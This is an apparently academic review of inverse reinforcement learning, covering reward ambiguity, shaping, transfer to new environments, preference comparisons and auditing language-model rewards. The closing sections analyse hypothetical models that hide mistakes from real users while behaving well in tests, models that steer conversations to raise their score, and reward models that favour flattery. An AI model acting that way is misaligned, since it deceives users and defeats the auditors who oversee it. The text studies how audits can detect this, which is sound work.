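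Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. A helper that chooses outings for someone doesn't need to know whether that person likes rain, as long as neither of them can change the weather. An economist who wants to know how much better off people are in a dry year does need to know whether they like rain, and can't learn this from any record of how they spend rainy and sunny days.

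### Which environments count

In Amin and Singh's theorem, uncertainty about how the weather affects the reward is experimental, because the theorem covers every set of transition rules on the given states, including rules that let the agent choose between a sunny day and a rainy one. If the learner can't set up that choice, the same uncertainty is representational.

Their theorem appears to contradict the result that shaping stays hidden under any change of transition rules. Skalse and colleagues note that adding states usually makes it possible to rewrite a task with rewards on transitions as a task with rewards on states. In the shaped version of the two-place world, for example, "walking from y to x" could become a state with a reward of 9. The theorem then implies that enough environments would reveal this reward, apart from its unit and zero point.

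However, the environments that would reveal shaping are strange. In one, the agent could walk from y to x repeatedly without going back to y in between. It would gain 9 each time and never lose the 9 for leaving x. If every walk has to start where the last one ended, no one can build such an environment, and experiments cannot reveal shaping.

An ambiguity is therefore representational only relative to a set of environments. Adding environments can turn a representational ambiguity into an experimental one, but never the reverse. In practice, the relevant set is the environments a learner can observe, which may be a few mazes or the range of tax rates a country has tried. An ambiguity that no experiment could reveal may still be harmful if the agent, or a machine acting for it, later faces a choice that the experiments could not offer.

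The table lists the ambiguities described so far. Each entry in the middle column assumes the learner's model of the agent is otherwise correct.

| Ambiguity | What removes it | When no observation removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How two states compare, such as y and z | An environment where the remaining candidates lead to different choices | No available environment makes the agent choose between them, even indirectly |
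| The unit of reward | Choices that trade the unknown reward against a known one | The agent acts only on its own reward, and the learner doesn't know its temperature |
| The zero point, which is the only shaping possible if rewards depend on states alone and any state can follow any other | Choices between stopping and continuing, with a known reward after the end | The process never ends |
| The constant reward that fits any behaviour | The odds of a noisily optimal agent, or the response to a small known bonus | The agent is optimal, may break ties in any way and receives no known bonus |
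| The true reward or its opposite, with a planner to match | Behaviour in tasks where the learner already knows the reward, if the agent plans in the same way everywhere | The learner assumes nothing about the planner |
| Shaping, with rewards on states and actions | Suitably different transition rules, or a different discount factor | The transition rules and discount factor are the same in every available environment |
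| Shaping, with rewards on transitions | A different discount factor | The discount factor is the same in every available environment |
| Next-state redistribution | Enough environments with different odds for each action's outcomes | The odds are fixed, or the reward for a given outcome is itself random |
| A reward for an exogenous variable | An environment where the agent can affect the variable | The agent can never affect it, and the reward may depend on it in any way |

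## Acting well in a new environment without knowing the exact reward

A learner that has run out of informative environments may still have to choose a policy for a new environment. The ambiguity does no harm if the same behaviour is optimal there under all the rewards the learner cannot tell apart. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, any behaviour can be optimal in the new environment under one of these rewards.

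### A perfect fit that settles nothing

Suppose the learner watches the agent in an environment where a gamble leads to x or z with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for arriving at x and 0 for arriving at z, so the gamble has an average reward of 0.5. In the new environment, the gamble leads to x 60 per cent of the time. Each row of the table gives a reward that fits the agent's original behaviour perfectly.

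| Reward for reaching x | Reward for reaching z | Average when x has a 50% chance | Average when x has a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 48 | −47 | 0.5 | 10 |
| −502 | 503 | 0.5 | −100 |

For any number L, rewards of 5L − 2 for x and 3 − 5L for z give an average of 0.5 in the old environment and L in the new one. The theorem extends this simultaneously to every state and action whose odds differ between the two environments. This works because two different sets of odds give two independent equations for the rewards, so some rewards satisfy both, whatever averages we choose. If the odds differ everywhere, one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly makes the worst policy in the new environment look like the best. More demonstrations in the old environment would not help, even if the agent were noisily optimal.

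The change in odds can be small. If x's chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent, a reward of 475.5 for x and −474.5 otherwise still averages 0.5 before the change and 10 after it. Skalse and colleagues mention robots that learn in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

These examples need enormous rewards, however, which a learner may have good reason to exclude. If it knows that every reward lies between 0 and 1, a reward with the right average at 50 per cent has an average that is wrong by at most 0.02 at 51 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of that size change a policy's value by at most 0.2.

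The theorem also depends on which inputs the reward can have, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the reward is a function of a state and an action, observing a noisily optimal agent leaves only shaping undetermined. Shaping can still mislead the learner badly, as it did when the doors were swapped in the two-place world. But in some groups of environments, exactly the same shaping is undetermined, so a learner can move between them safely.

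### When two environments settle a third

Rolland and colleagues assume that rewards depend on states and actions and that the agent is noisily optimal. They show that a learner that has watched the agent in two environments can predict its behaviour in a third exactly when the learner would learn nothing new about the reward by watching it there. Watching the third environment would rule out any remaining reward that predicts the wrong behaviour there. If it would rule out none, they all predict the right behaviour, and the learner can use any of them. If it would rule one out, a learner that chose that reward would predict the wrong behaviour.

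One can check the condition before observing the third environment. Including that environment in the learner's equations adds one unknown value for each state, so the rank (the number of independent equations) rises by at least the number of states. If it rises by exactly that number, the new equations determine only the new values. If it rises by more, they also constrain the reward further, and at least one reward that fits the first two environments leads to a worse policy in the third.

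Rolland and colleagues' windy maze has 400 states, counting the wind directions, and its reward cannot be identified from any number of agents. After four agents, though, the transfer condition held for other wind distributions. Planning with the recovered reward under winds the learner had never observed produced the same policy as planning with the true reward.

The investment model gave a similar result. The learner's equations had a rank of 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799. The random shocks to productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 in the two observed environments. The learner could still predict the firm's investment when the standard deviation was 0.6, fifteen times the larger observed value. The condition held, meaning the third environment raised the rank by exactly 400.

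This prediction did not require assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, which is the assumption that had identified the reward exactly. Because investment turned into capital by the same rule in all three environments, the assumption would matter if someone also changed that rule, for example by making some projects fail.

One can also use the condition to check whether two discount factors are enough to predict behaviour at any other. Rolland and colleagues prove that they are if at least one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same place whether it takes that action before or after another. On an endless grid, for example, going right and then up leads to the same square as going up and then right. The order may matter at the edge of a maze, but two discount factors were still enough in the researchers' maze. They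 also give an example with two actions that don't commute where two discount factors are not enough.

### Payments, taxes and closed paths

Economists call a prediction about behaviour under changed conditions a counterfactual. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions, and write that assessing its effect requires knowing investors' preferences for trading. The shaping argument shows that some counterfactuals require less knowledge of preferences than this.

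The rewards that fit a noisily optimal agent's old behaviour differ only by shaping. Adding a known amount to the reward for an action, without changing the transition rules or discount factor, leaves these differences unchanged, so the rewards all predict the same new behaviour. They also agree after an action is removed, because the shaping terms for the remaining actions still cancel. If a new action is added, their predictions can differ, because the learner knows nothing about the reward for taking it.

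In the two-place world, the misleading candidate gives a reward of 0 for staying, −9 for leaving x and 9 for leaving y. The table compares how often an agent at x would stay there under this candidate and under the true reward, with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Change | True reward | Reward that pays nothing for staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71% | 71% |
| A payment of 1 each time the agent stays at x | 94% | 94% |
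| A tax that takes half of any reward or penalty for leaving | 78% | 61% |
| The two doors are swapped | 71% | Almost 0% |

The payment also raises the long-run value of starting at x by about 7.2 under either candidate reward. The gain is the same because shaping lowers the value of x by the same amount before and after the change.

The proportional tax halves the shaping terms for leaving but not those for staying, so they no longer cancel. As a result, the two rewards lead to opposite predictions about whether the agent will stay more or less often than before. Taxing all rewards at the same rate would avoid this because it would shrink every shaping term by the same proportion.

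So an economist could predict how investors would respond to a fixed charge per trade without knowing their full preferences, but would have to know how much they value a dollar relative to the noise in their choices. The charge must also leave prices and the investors' other prospects unchanged. The argument does not work for a perfectly optimal agent, because if it always goes to x, we cannot tell from its behaviour how large a payment would make it go to y.

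### How different the environments need to be

The rank test and the transfer condition both assume that the learner knows the agent's action probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how misleading this assumption can be when data are limited.

In their example, an agent moves between x and y, and its reward is 1 at x and 0 at y. In the first environment, it arrives at y three times in four, whatever it does. In the second, it arrives at y one time in four, except that one action available at y raises this chance slightly, say by one percentage point. The two environments pass the rank test, so perfect knowledge of the agent's policies would identify the reward up to a constant.

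The opposite of the true reward is −1 at x and 0 at y. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that wants to be at x takes the special action about 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent that wants to avoid x takes it about 50.2 per cent of the time. The learner would need about 50,000 visits to y before this difference amounted to two standard errors, so the original data would hardly reveal that it had picked the wrong sign. But in an environment where the agent can choose to stay at x, and always returns there from y, the first agent stays 66 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent.

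Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how far apart two environments are by the angle between their spaces of shaping rewards. Each space is flat and has one dimension for each state. Any two of these spaces share the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is always zero, and the relevant angle is the second, θ. If θ is large, a reward close to both spaces must be close to constant. If θ is small, a reward far from constant can lie close to both, and the learner will have trouble detecting it in either environment. The rank test checks only whether θ is greater than zero.

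Suppose the learned reward explains the agent's behaviour in both environments with a loss of at most δ. The loss from using it in any other environment with the same states, actions and discount factor is then at most

δ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on how the agent's noise works and on the size of the possible rewards, among other things.

In the world with two places, θ is 84 degrees if the second environment swaps the doors completely. If each door leads to the wrong place only one time in ten, θ is about 6 degrees and the guarantee is 150 times weaker than with a full swap, other things being equal. At one time in a hundred, θ is 0.6 degrees and the guarantee is about 18,000 times weaker, even though all three pairs of environments pass the rank test.

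Halving a small angle makes the bound four times as large. To compensate, the learner has to explain the demonstrations four times as accurately, which takes about 16 times as many demonstrations according to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis of their learning algorithm.

The guarantee is very loose. For rewards of at most 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound for a softmax agent is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and that their conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. The angle is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

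Their experiments support this use. They learned rewards from two agents in a windy maze, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and widened the angle. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and led to better policies, both in a south wind and in a maze without wind where each action had the effect of a different action.

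A learner that has observed only one environment needs the new one to be similar. For such a learner, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by a term proportional to D² sin²(θ), where θ is now the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the largest distance between two rewards the learner considers possible. A small change in the transition rules causes a limited loss, but only because the learner has limited the size of the rewards in advance, as in the example with the 51 per cent chance of x.

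Villin and colleagues used the same angles to construct two kinds of sets, each containing ten random environments. In the first kind, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to every other. In the second, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

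| Method | All environments very different | Some environments much more alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned from all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned from environments chosen for their information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copied actions. Cycling through the environments worked well when each revealed something different, but it wasted demonstrations when several were nearly the same. Villin and colleagues bound the loss that no number of demonstrations can remove. Their bound grows with the square of the largest reward the learner allows, and with how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on features of the reward that none of the observed environments reveal.

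### Choosing when the remaining rewards disagree

If the transfer condition fails and no further observation is possible, the learner has to choose among policies that are optimal under different feasible rewards. It could pick any feasible reward and optimise it. It could minimise its largest possible loss, but it must then limit the size of the rewards, since otherwise every policy's largest possible loss may be infinite. Or it could minimise its average loss over the feasible set, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* does.

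A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. The learner therefore only has to find the centroid of the feasible set and plan with that. The centroid depends on how the set is bounded. If all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, some policies can start out more likely than others, which the paper treats as hidden prior knowledge. The paper instead bounds the agent's long-run values, so that every policy the agent might show starts out equally likely. This equality holds in the observed environment but may fail in the new one.

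For an optimal agent, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the action the agent took in each state it visited and 0 to the others. For the usual noisily optimal agent, the centroid reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability. The learner can estimate both centroids from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition rules. In the original environment, planning with either one gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

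These are the logarithmic rewards again, which take no account of where an action leads. If the doors are swapped in the world with two places, a learner that plans with the centroid still takes the agent's old favourite actions, A at x and B at y. A now leads from x to y, and B leads back to y, so the learner stays at y forever, the worst outcome under the true reward. This happens because the centroid treats the two places as equally good. The bounds are symmetrical, so for every feasible reward that makes x a better place to be than y, the set contains one that makes x worse by the same amount.

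The paper's simulations show the same tendency. In a 10-by-10 grid, the researchers reversed the effects of the arrow actions and planned with the centroid. The resulting policies largely repeated the expert's actions from the original grid, much like a policy designed to imitate the expert as closely as possible. Averaging may be fair when nothing is known about the rewards, but a little knowledge would have helped far more here. A learner that knew the reward depended only on the place would have inferred that x was better and stayed there.

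Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors in estimating a reward affect planning in a new environment. The learner has demonstrations from a noisily optimal expert in one environment and a record of transitions, without rewards, from another. It can estimate the reward first and then plan with it, but any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. They assume that the learner has already settled the ambiguity in the reward by fixing the average reward in each state, as economists do with an anchor action. Their method, which they call minimax, therefore does not protect the learner against the worst feasible reward.

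Hao and colleagues solve both problems together. Their learner fits long-run values to the equations of both environments, using a second set of functions to find and correct the largest failures of those equations. With unlimited data, this gives the same answer as the two-step method. With limited data, it removes the main effect of an imperfect fit to the demonstrations, but not the error from misjudging the first environment's transition rules.

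They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, with no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and a low temperature in the new environment, the mean squared error in the estimated state values fell from 83.4 with the two-step method to 6.7. But the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two-step method had mostly chosen suitable treatments, even though its estimates of how well its policy would do were far off.

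Better estimation cannot repair a wrong anchor, because both methods would then converge to the same wrong reward.

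## Human comparisons and language models as sources of evidence

An anchor supplies numbers that an agent's behaviour does not determine. A person who judges behaviour can supply some of them too. The learner shows the person two recordings, asks which is better, and tries to infer the reward behind the answers. That reward belongs to the person judging, regardless of who is acting in the recordings.

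### What comparisons reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out what an unlimited supply of such answers would reveal. They call a finite stretch of a trajectory a fragment, which may be as short as one step or even empty. In their noisy model, the person prefers fragment B to fragment A with probability

exp(G(B)/λ) / [exp(G(A)/λ) + exp(G(B)/λ)],

where G is the total discounted reward along a fragment and λ is the person's temperature. This is the softmax rule again, with two recordings in place of the agent's actions.

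If the learner knows λ and may ask about fragments of any length, these probabilities determine the reward for every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. Suppose a person with a temperature of 1 values x, y and z at 1, 0.4 and 0. They prefer a step at x to the empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, a step at y 60 per cent and a step at z 50 per cent. The logarithms of these odds are 1, 0.4 and 0, the same as the person's values. The learner can also identify the reward's zero point, which it cannot infer from behaviour in an endless process.

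Such questions also reveal shaping. In the two-place world, staying at x for a step and leaving it are equally good under the true reward. If the reward were instead −9 for leaving x and 9 for coming back, the person would prefer staying, with odds of about 8,000 to 1.

But people may not judge fragments as the model assumes. Few could say how one second of driving compares with nothing, and they may judge a fragment partly by where it leads. In the three-place world, staying at y for a step and walking from y to x both give a reward of 0.4, so the model predicts an even split. A person who thinks ahead will favour the walk, because starting the next step at x instead of y is worth an extra 0.54 at a discount factor of 0.9. They choose the walk 63 per cent of the time, and the learner infers that the reward for walking to x is 0.54 higher than the reward for staying. If the person also allows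 for how good each starting place was, the learner ends up with a shaped version of the true reward. Planning with this version is safe as long as the learner attaches it to transitions and the discount factor doesn't change.

People may find it easier to judge a complete attempt at a task. But when the learner asks only about whole trajectories, the odds give the differences between their totals, and some shaping becomes undetectable again. A shaping term lowers a trajectory's total by the potential of its starting state, so it changes no comparison if all the starting states have the same potential. The misleading reward in the two-place world uses a potential of 10 at x and 0 at y. If every trajectory starts at x, all the totals fall by 10 and the answers stay the same. If some start at y, a single question can distinguish the two rewards, because staying at x forever is worth 10 more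 than staying at y forever under the true reward but the same under the misleading one.

### Why mistakes are informative

A person who never makes mistakes would often tell the learner less than a person who sometimes does. Asked to choose between a step at x and a step at y, the first person would always pick x, whether y was worth 0.4 or 0.9. A noisy person with a temperature of 1 would pick x 65 per cent of the time if y was worth 0.4 and 52 per cent of the time if it was worth 0.9. The learner can therefore work out the difference in value between x and y from a single pair of recordings, if it can ask about that pair often enough.

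Without noise, the learner has to rely on trade-offs between rewards. Two steps at y are worth 0.76 and three are worth 1.08, so a careful judge prefers one step at x to two at y, and three at y to one at x. These preferences show that y is worth between 0.37 and 0.53 times as much as x, and other combinations narrow the range further. Skalse and colleagues give an example where a single tie is enough. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ, doing the second once is exactly as good as doing the first twice in a row, and only a change of unit preserves that tie. They also describe an environment without trade-offs, where only the first step gives a reward. A perfect ranking of its fragments shows only that this reward is positive.

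Such gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a doctor ranks full recovery above partial recovery and partial recovery above none. From this ranking alone, a machine can't determine whether a treatment that always leads to partial recovery is better than one with an even chance of full recovery or none. Asking the doctor to choose between the two treatments would settle it, even if there were no noise in the doctor's choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between lotteries in the same way.

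The table lists what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined in a fixed environment, assuming unlimited data and a known temperature where there is noise. An impossible transition is one that the transition rules exclude, and an unreachable transition is one that never occurs from any starting state.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
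| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless ranking of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions and the unit, and in some environments any change that keeps the order and sign of the rewards |
| Noiseless ranking of whole trajectories | At least the shaping and unreachable transitions above, and the unit |
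| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly the shaping and unreachable transitions above, and the unit |

Skalse and colleagues stress that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Someone who chooses wrongly one time in ten, however different the recordings are, would seem to prefer x to y by 2.2, y to z by 2.2, and x to z by 2.2. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, 4.4, so the mismatch could at least reveal that the learner's model was wrong.

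Noise and disagreement are harder to tell apart when each answer comes from a different person. If 65 of 100 people choose x over y, all 100 may slightly prefer x and answer with some noise, or 65 may strongly prefer x and 35 strongly prefer y. A learner that treats the crowd as one noisy person would infer a mild preference for x in both cases.

### A free number for every prompt

Developers of language models rely on comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that gives the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the usual formula. For a prompt q, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer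 b is

1 / (1 + exp[r(q, b) − r(q, a)]),

where r is the score.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt depend only on the difference between their scores, so adding a number f(q) that depends only on the prompt q doesn't change them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof of this that also covers rankings of more than two answers. Suppose two poems for the same request score 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question score 12 and 10. Scores of 2 and 0 for the medical answers would fit the same data, although the better medical answer would then score lower than the better poem instead of higher.

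Each prompt corresponds to the starting state of a trajectory, and f(q) corresponds to a potential with its sign reversed. Skalse and colleagues' judge can compare trajectories with different starting states, so the potential must be the same at all of them. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, f(q) can take any value for each prompt.

This is harmless if the developers use the scores only to choose between answers to one prompt. It is also harmless in standard RLHF, where the developers penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy under this penalty as

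π(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) exp(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q),

where π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(q) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(q) to every score multiplies the exponential and Z(q) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

The free numbers do matter when someone compares scores across prompts. A filter that blocked every answer scoring below 5 would block both poems and neither medical answer, although nobody has judged the poems worse. The free numbers also matter if the model can influence which prompts it receives. It can't do this in a single exchange, but in a conversation each answer affects what the user writes next. A model trained to maximise its total score over a conversation could gain 9 points a turn by steering users from poetry to questions about their health.

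Comparisons across prompts would fix the free numbers relative to one another. If people preferred the better poem to the better medical answer 73 per cent of the time, the poem's score would have to be 1 higher than that answer's, so the medical answers would score 2 and 0. Each such comparison links two prompts, and once all the prompts are connected, only one constant remains free. However, these questions are odd, and people might judge which writer did better at the assigned task rather than which answer is worth more.

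Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can also leave it unclear which features of an answer people like. Yang and colleagues note that reward models may give high scores for length or flattery. If the better answer in every training pair were also the longer one, a reward for length would fit the data as well as a reward for quality. This ambiguity is experimental, because adding pairs in which the longer answer is worse would remove it. Many earlier remedies required developers to name the misleading feature in advance. Yang and colleagues instead train the reward model to separate features that explain the preferences from features that do not, and report that its scores became less sensitive to length and flattery. Their method still needs training pairs in which the two kinds of feature do not occur together.

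### Inferring the objective of a language model

An auditor may want to work in the other direction and infer a reward from a trained model's answers. Solving the formula for the best policy gives

r(q, a) = β log[π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q)] + β log Z(q).

This closely resembles the formula for a noisily optimal agent, with β log Z(q) as the unknown value of the starting state. An auditor who could compute both models' probabilities could therefore calculate a reward that explains the change from one to the other, up to an additive constant for each prompt. But such a reward exists for any two models that can produce the same answers, however the developers trained them. Its existence doesn't show that the model optimizes for it, just as a perfect fit to an agent's behavior doesn't identify the agent's planner.

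Published attempts have looked for simpler rewards, using samples of text. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward they had chosen. They then treated text from the trained models as good examples and toxic text from the original models as bad ones, and fitted a reward that scored the good examples higher. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one.

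The researchers also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text was 12.4 per cent before any RLHF, 6.7 per cent with the original reward and 6.2 per cent with the inferred one. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The close agreement between the last two is weak evidence that the inferred reward has the same effect as the original, because the original had hardly changed the model's behaviour.

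Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but assigned different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it may reflect the range of human preferences. However, all 60 rewards came from one model trained on one known reward, so the variety is evidence about the fitting method rather than about human preferences. Some of it may also be superficial. Subtracting 10 from scores of 10 for harmless text and 0 for toxic text gives 0 and −10, which turns a reward for harmless text into a penalty for toxic text but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

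In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They collect pairs of short continuations of the same prompts, one from a model trained to avoid toxic text and one from its counterpart without that training, and assume that the trained model's reward usually favours the trained model's continuation. They model the reward as a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, start with a broad distribution over the weights, and update it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

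The researchers measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which falls as the plausible weights cover a smaller volume. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 when they fitted the reward in a single round. The two versions identified which continuation came from the trained model with similar accuracy, at 75.2 and 76.0 per cent.

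The enormous difference in volume is again a poor guide because there are many unknowns. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the typical range of a weight narrowed by only about 16 per cent over five rounds. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether evidence arrives all at once or in five parts, so the tighter distribution must come from additional pairs or from the way the researchers approximated and fitted it. Only additional pairs would be new evidence about the reward.

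A more practical test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward. This is a problem of transfer to a new environment, because rewards that agree on ordinary text can disagree about text that neither model had written, and training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest.

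Bou and colleagues also checked whether the auditor could detect text where its estimate was unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and used the spread of plausible rewards for each answer to guess which prompts they had altered. The spread was larger for answers to altered prompts than for answers to ordinary ones in 86 to 88 per cent of random pairings, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Using an ordinary toxicity score instead gave 56 to 58 per cent. With a weighted sum of features, however, the spread grows almost automatically as a text's features move away from the average. A large spread is a useful warning that a text is unusual, but it doesn't show that the true reward is among the plausible ones.

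The shrinking distribution covers only rewards of the assumed form. In this study, the reward depends on the continuation but not on the prompt, the features are fixed, and the researchers set the temperature. If a model's reward depended on whether its answer suited the question, that reward would lie outside this set, and more rounds would only make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer. The researchers could check their result because they had trained the model on a known toxicity score. An auditor of a commercial model would usually have no single known reward to check against.

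### When the agent recognises the test

An auditor usually sees a model in tests, and the model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose one model's reward favours admitting mistakes everywhere, while another's favours admitting them in tests and hiding them from real users. If both models always recognise a test, and their actions in a test don't affect what happens later, they behave identically in every test, so both rewards stay in the feasible set however many tests the auditor runs. In the weather example, the learner could watch the agent on both sunny and rainy days, but here the auditor sees the model only in tests.

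In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, could tell a random test from a random real interaction 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a human baseline. Because the models were asked, the experiment doesn't show whether they notice tests unprompted. It also didn't measure whether they behave differently in tests or what rewards they have. The inference that some rewards would remain indistinguishable is separate, and it requires a model that both recognises tests and acts on that knowledge.

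The auditor still gets some evidence if the model recognizes tests imperfectly. Suppose that for the consistent model, hiding a mistake is always worth 1 less than admitting it. For the other model, hiding it is worth 1 less in a test and 1 more in real use. Both have a temperature of 1. The table shows how often each model hides a mistake in a test, given the probability it assigns to being in a test.

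| Probability the model assigns to being tested | Consistent model hides the mistake | Other model hides the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 99% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 26.9% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 50.0% |

At 90 per cent, about 500 tests would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors, but at 99 per cent it would take about 50,000. Making tests more realistic can therefore help far more than running more of them. An auditor can also vary how realistic the tests are and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A change would show that the model responds to signs of testing, but the auditor would still have to find out why. For example, a model that behaves well in tests only because it expects bad results to lead to retraining may have the same reward inside and outside tests, but different beliefs about the consequences.

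Observing real use would provide the missing environment directly, at least for common situations. The auditor would still have no evidence about rare situations that nobody can reproduce convincingly in a test, and a model's reward may matter most in some of these.
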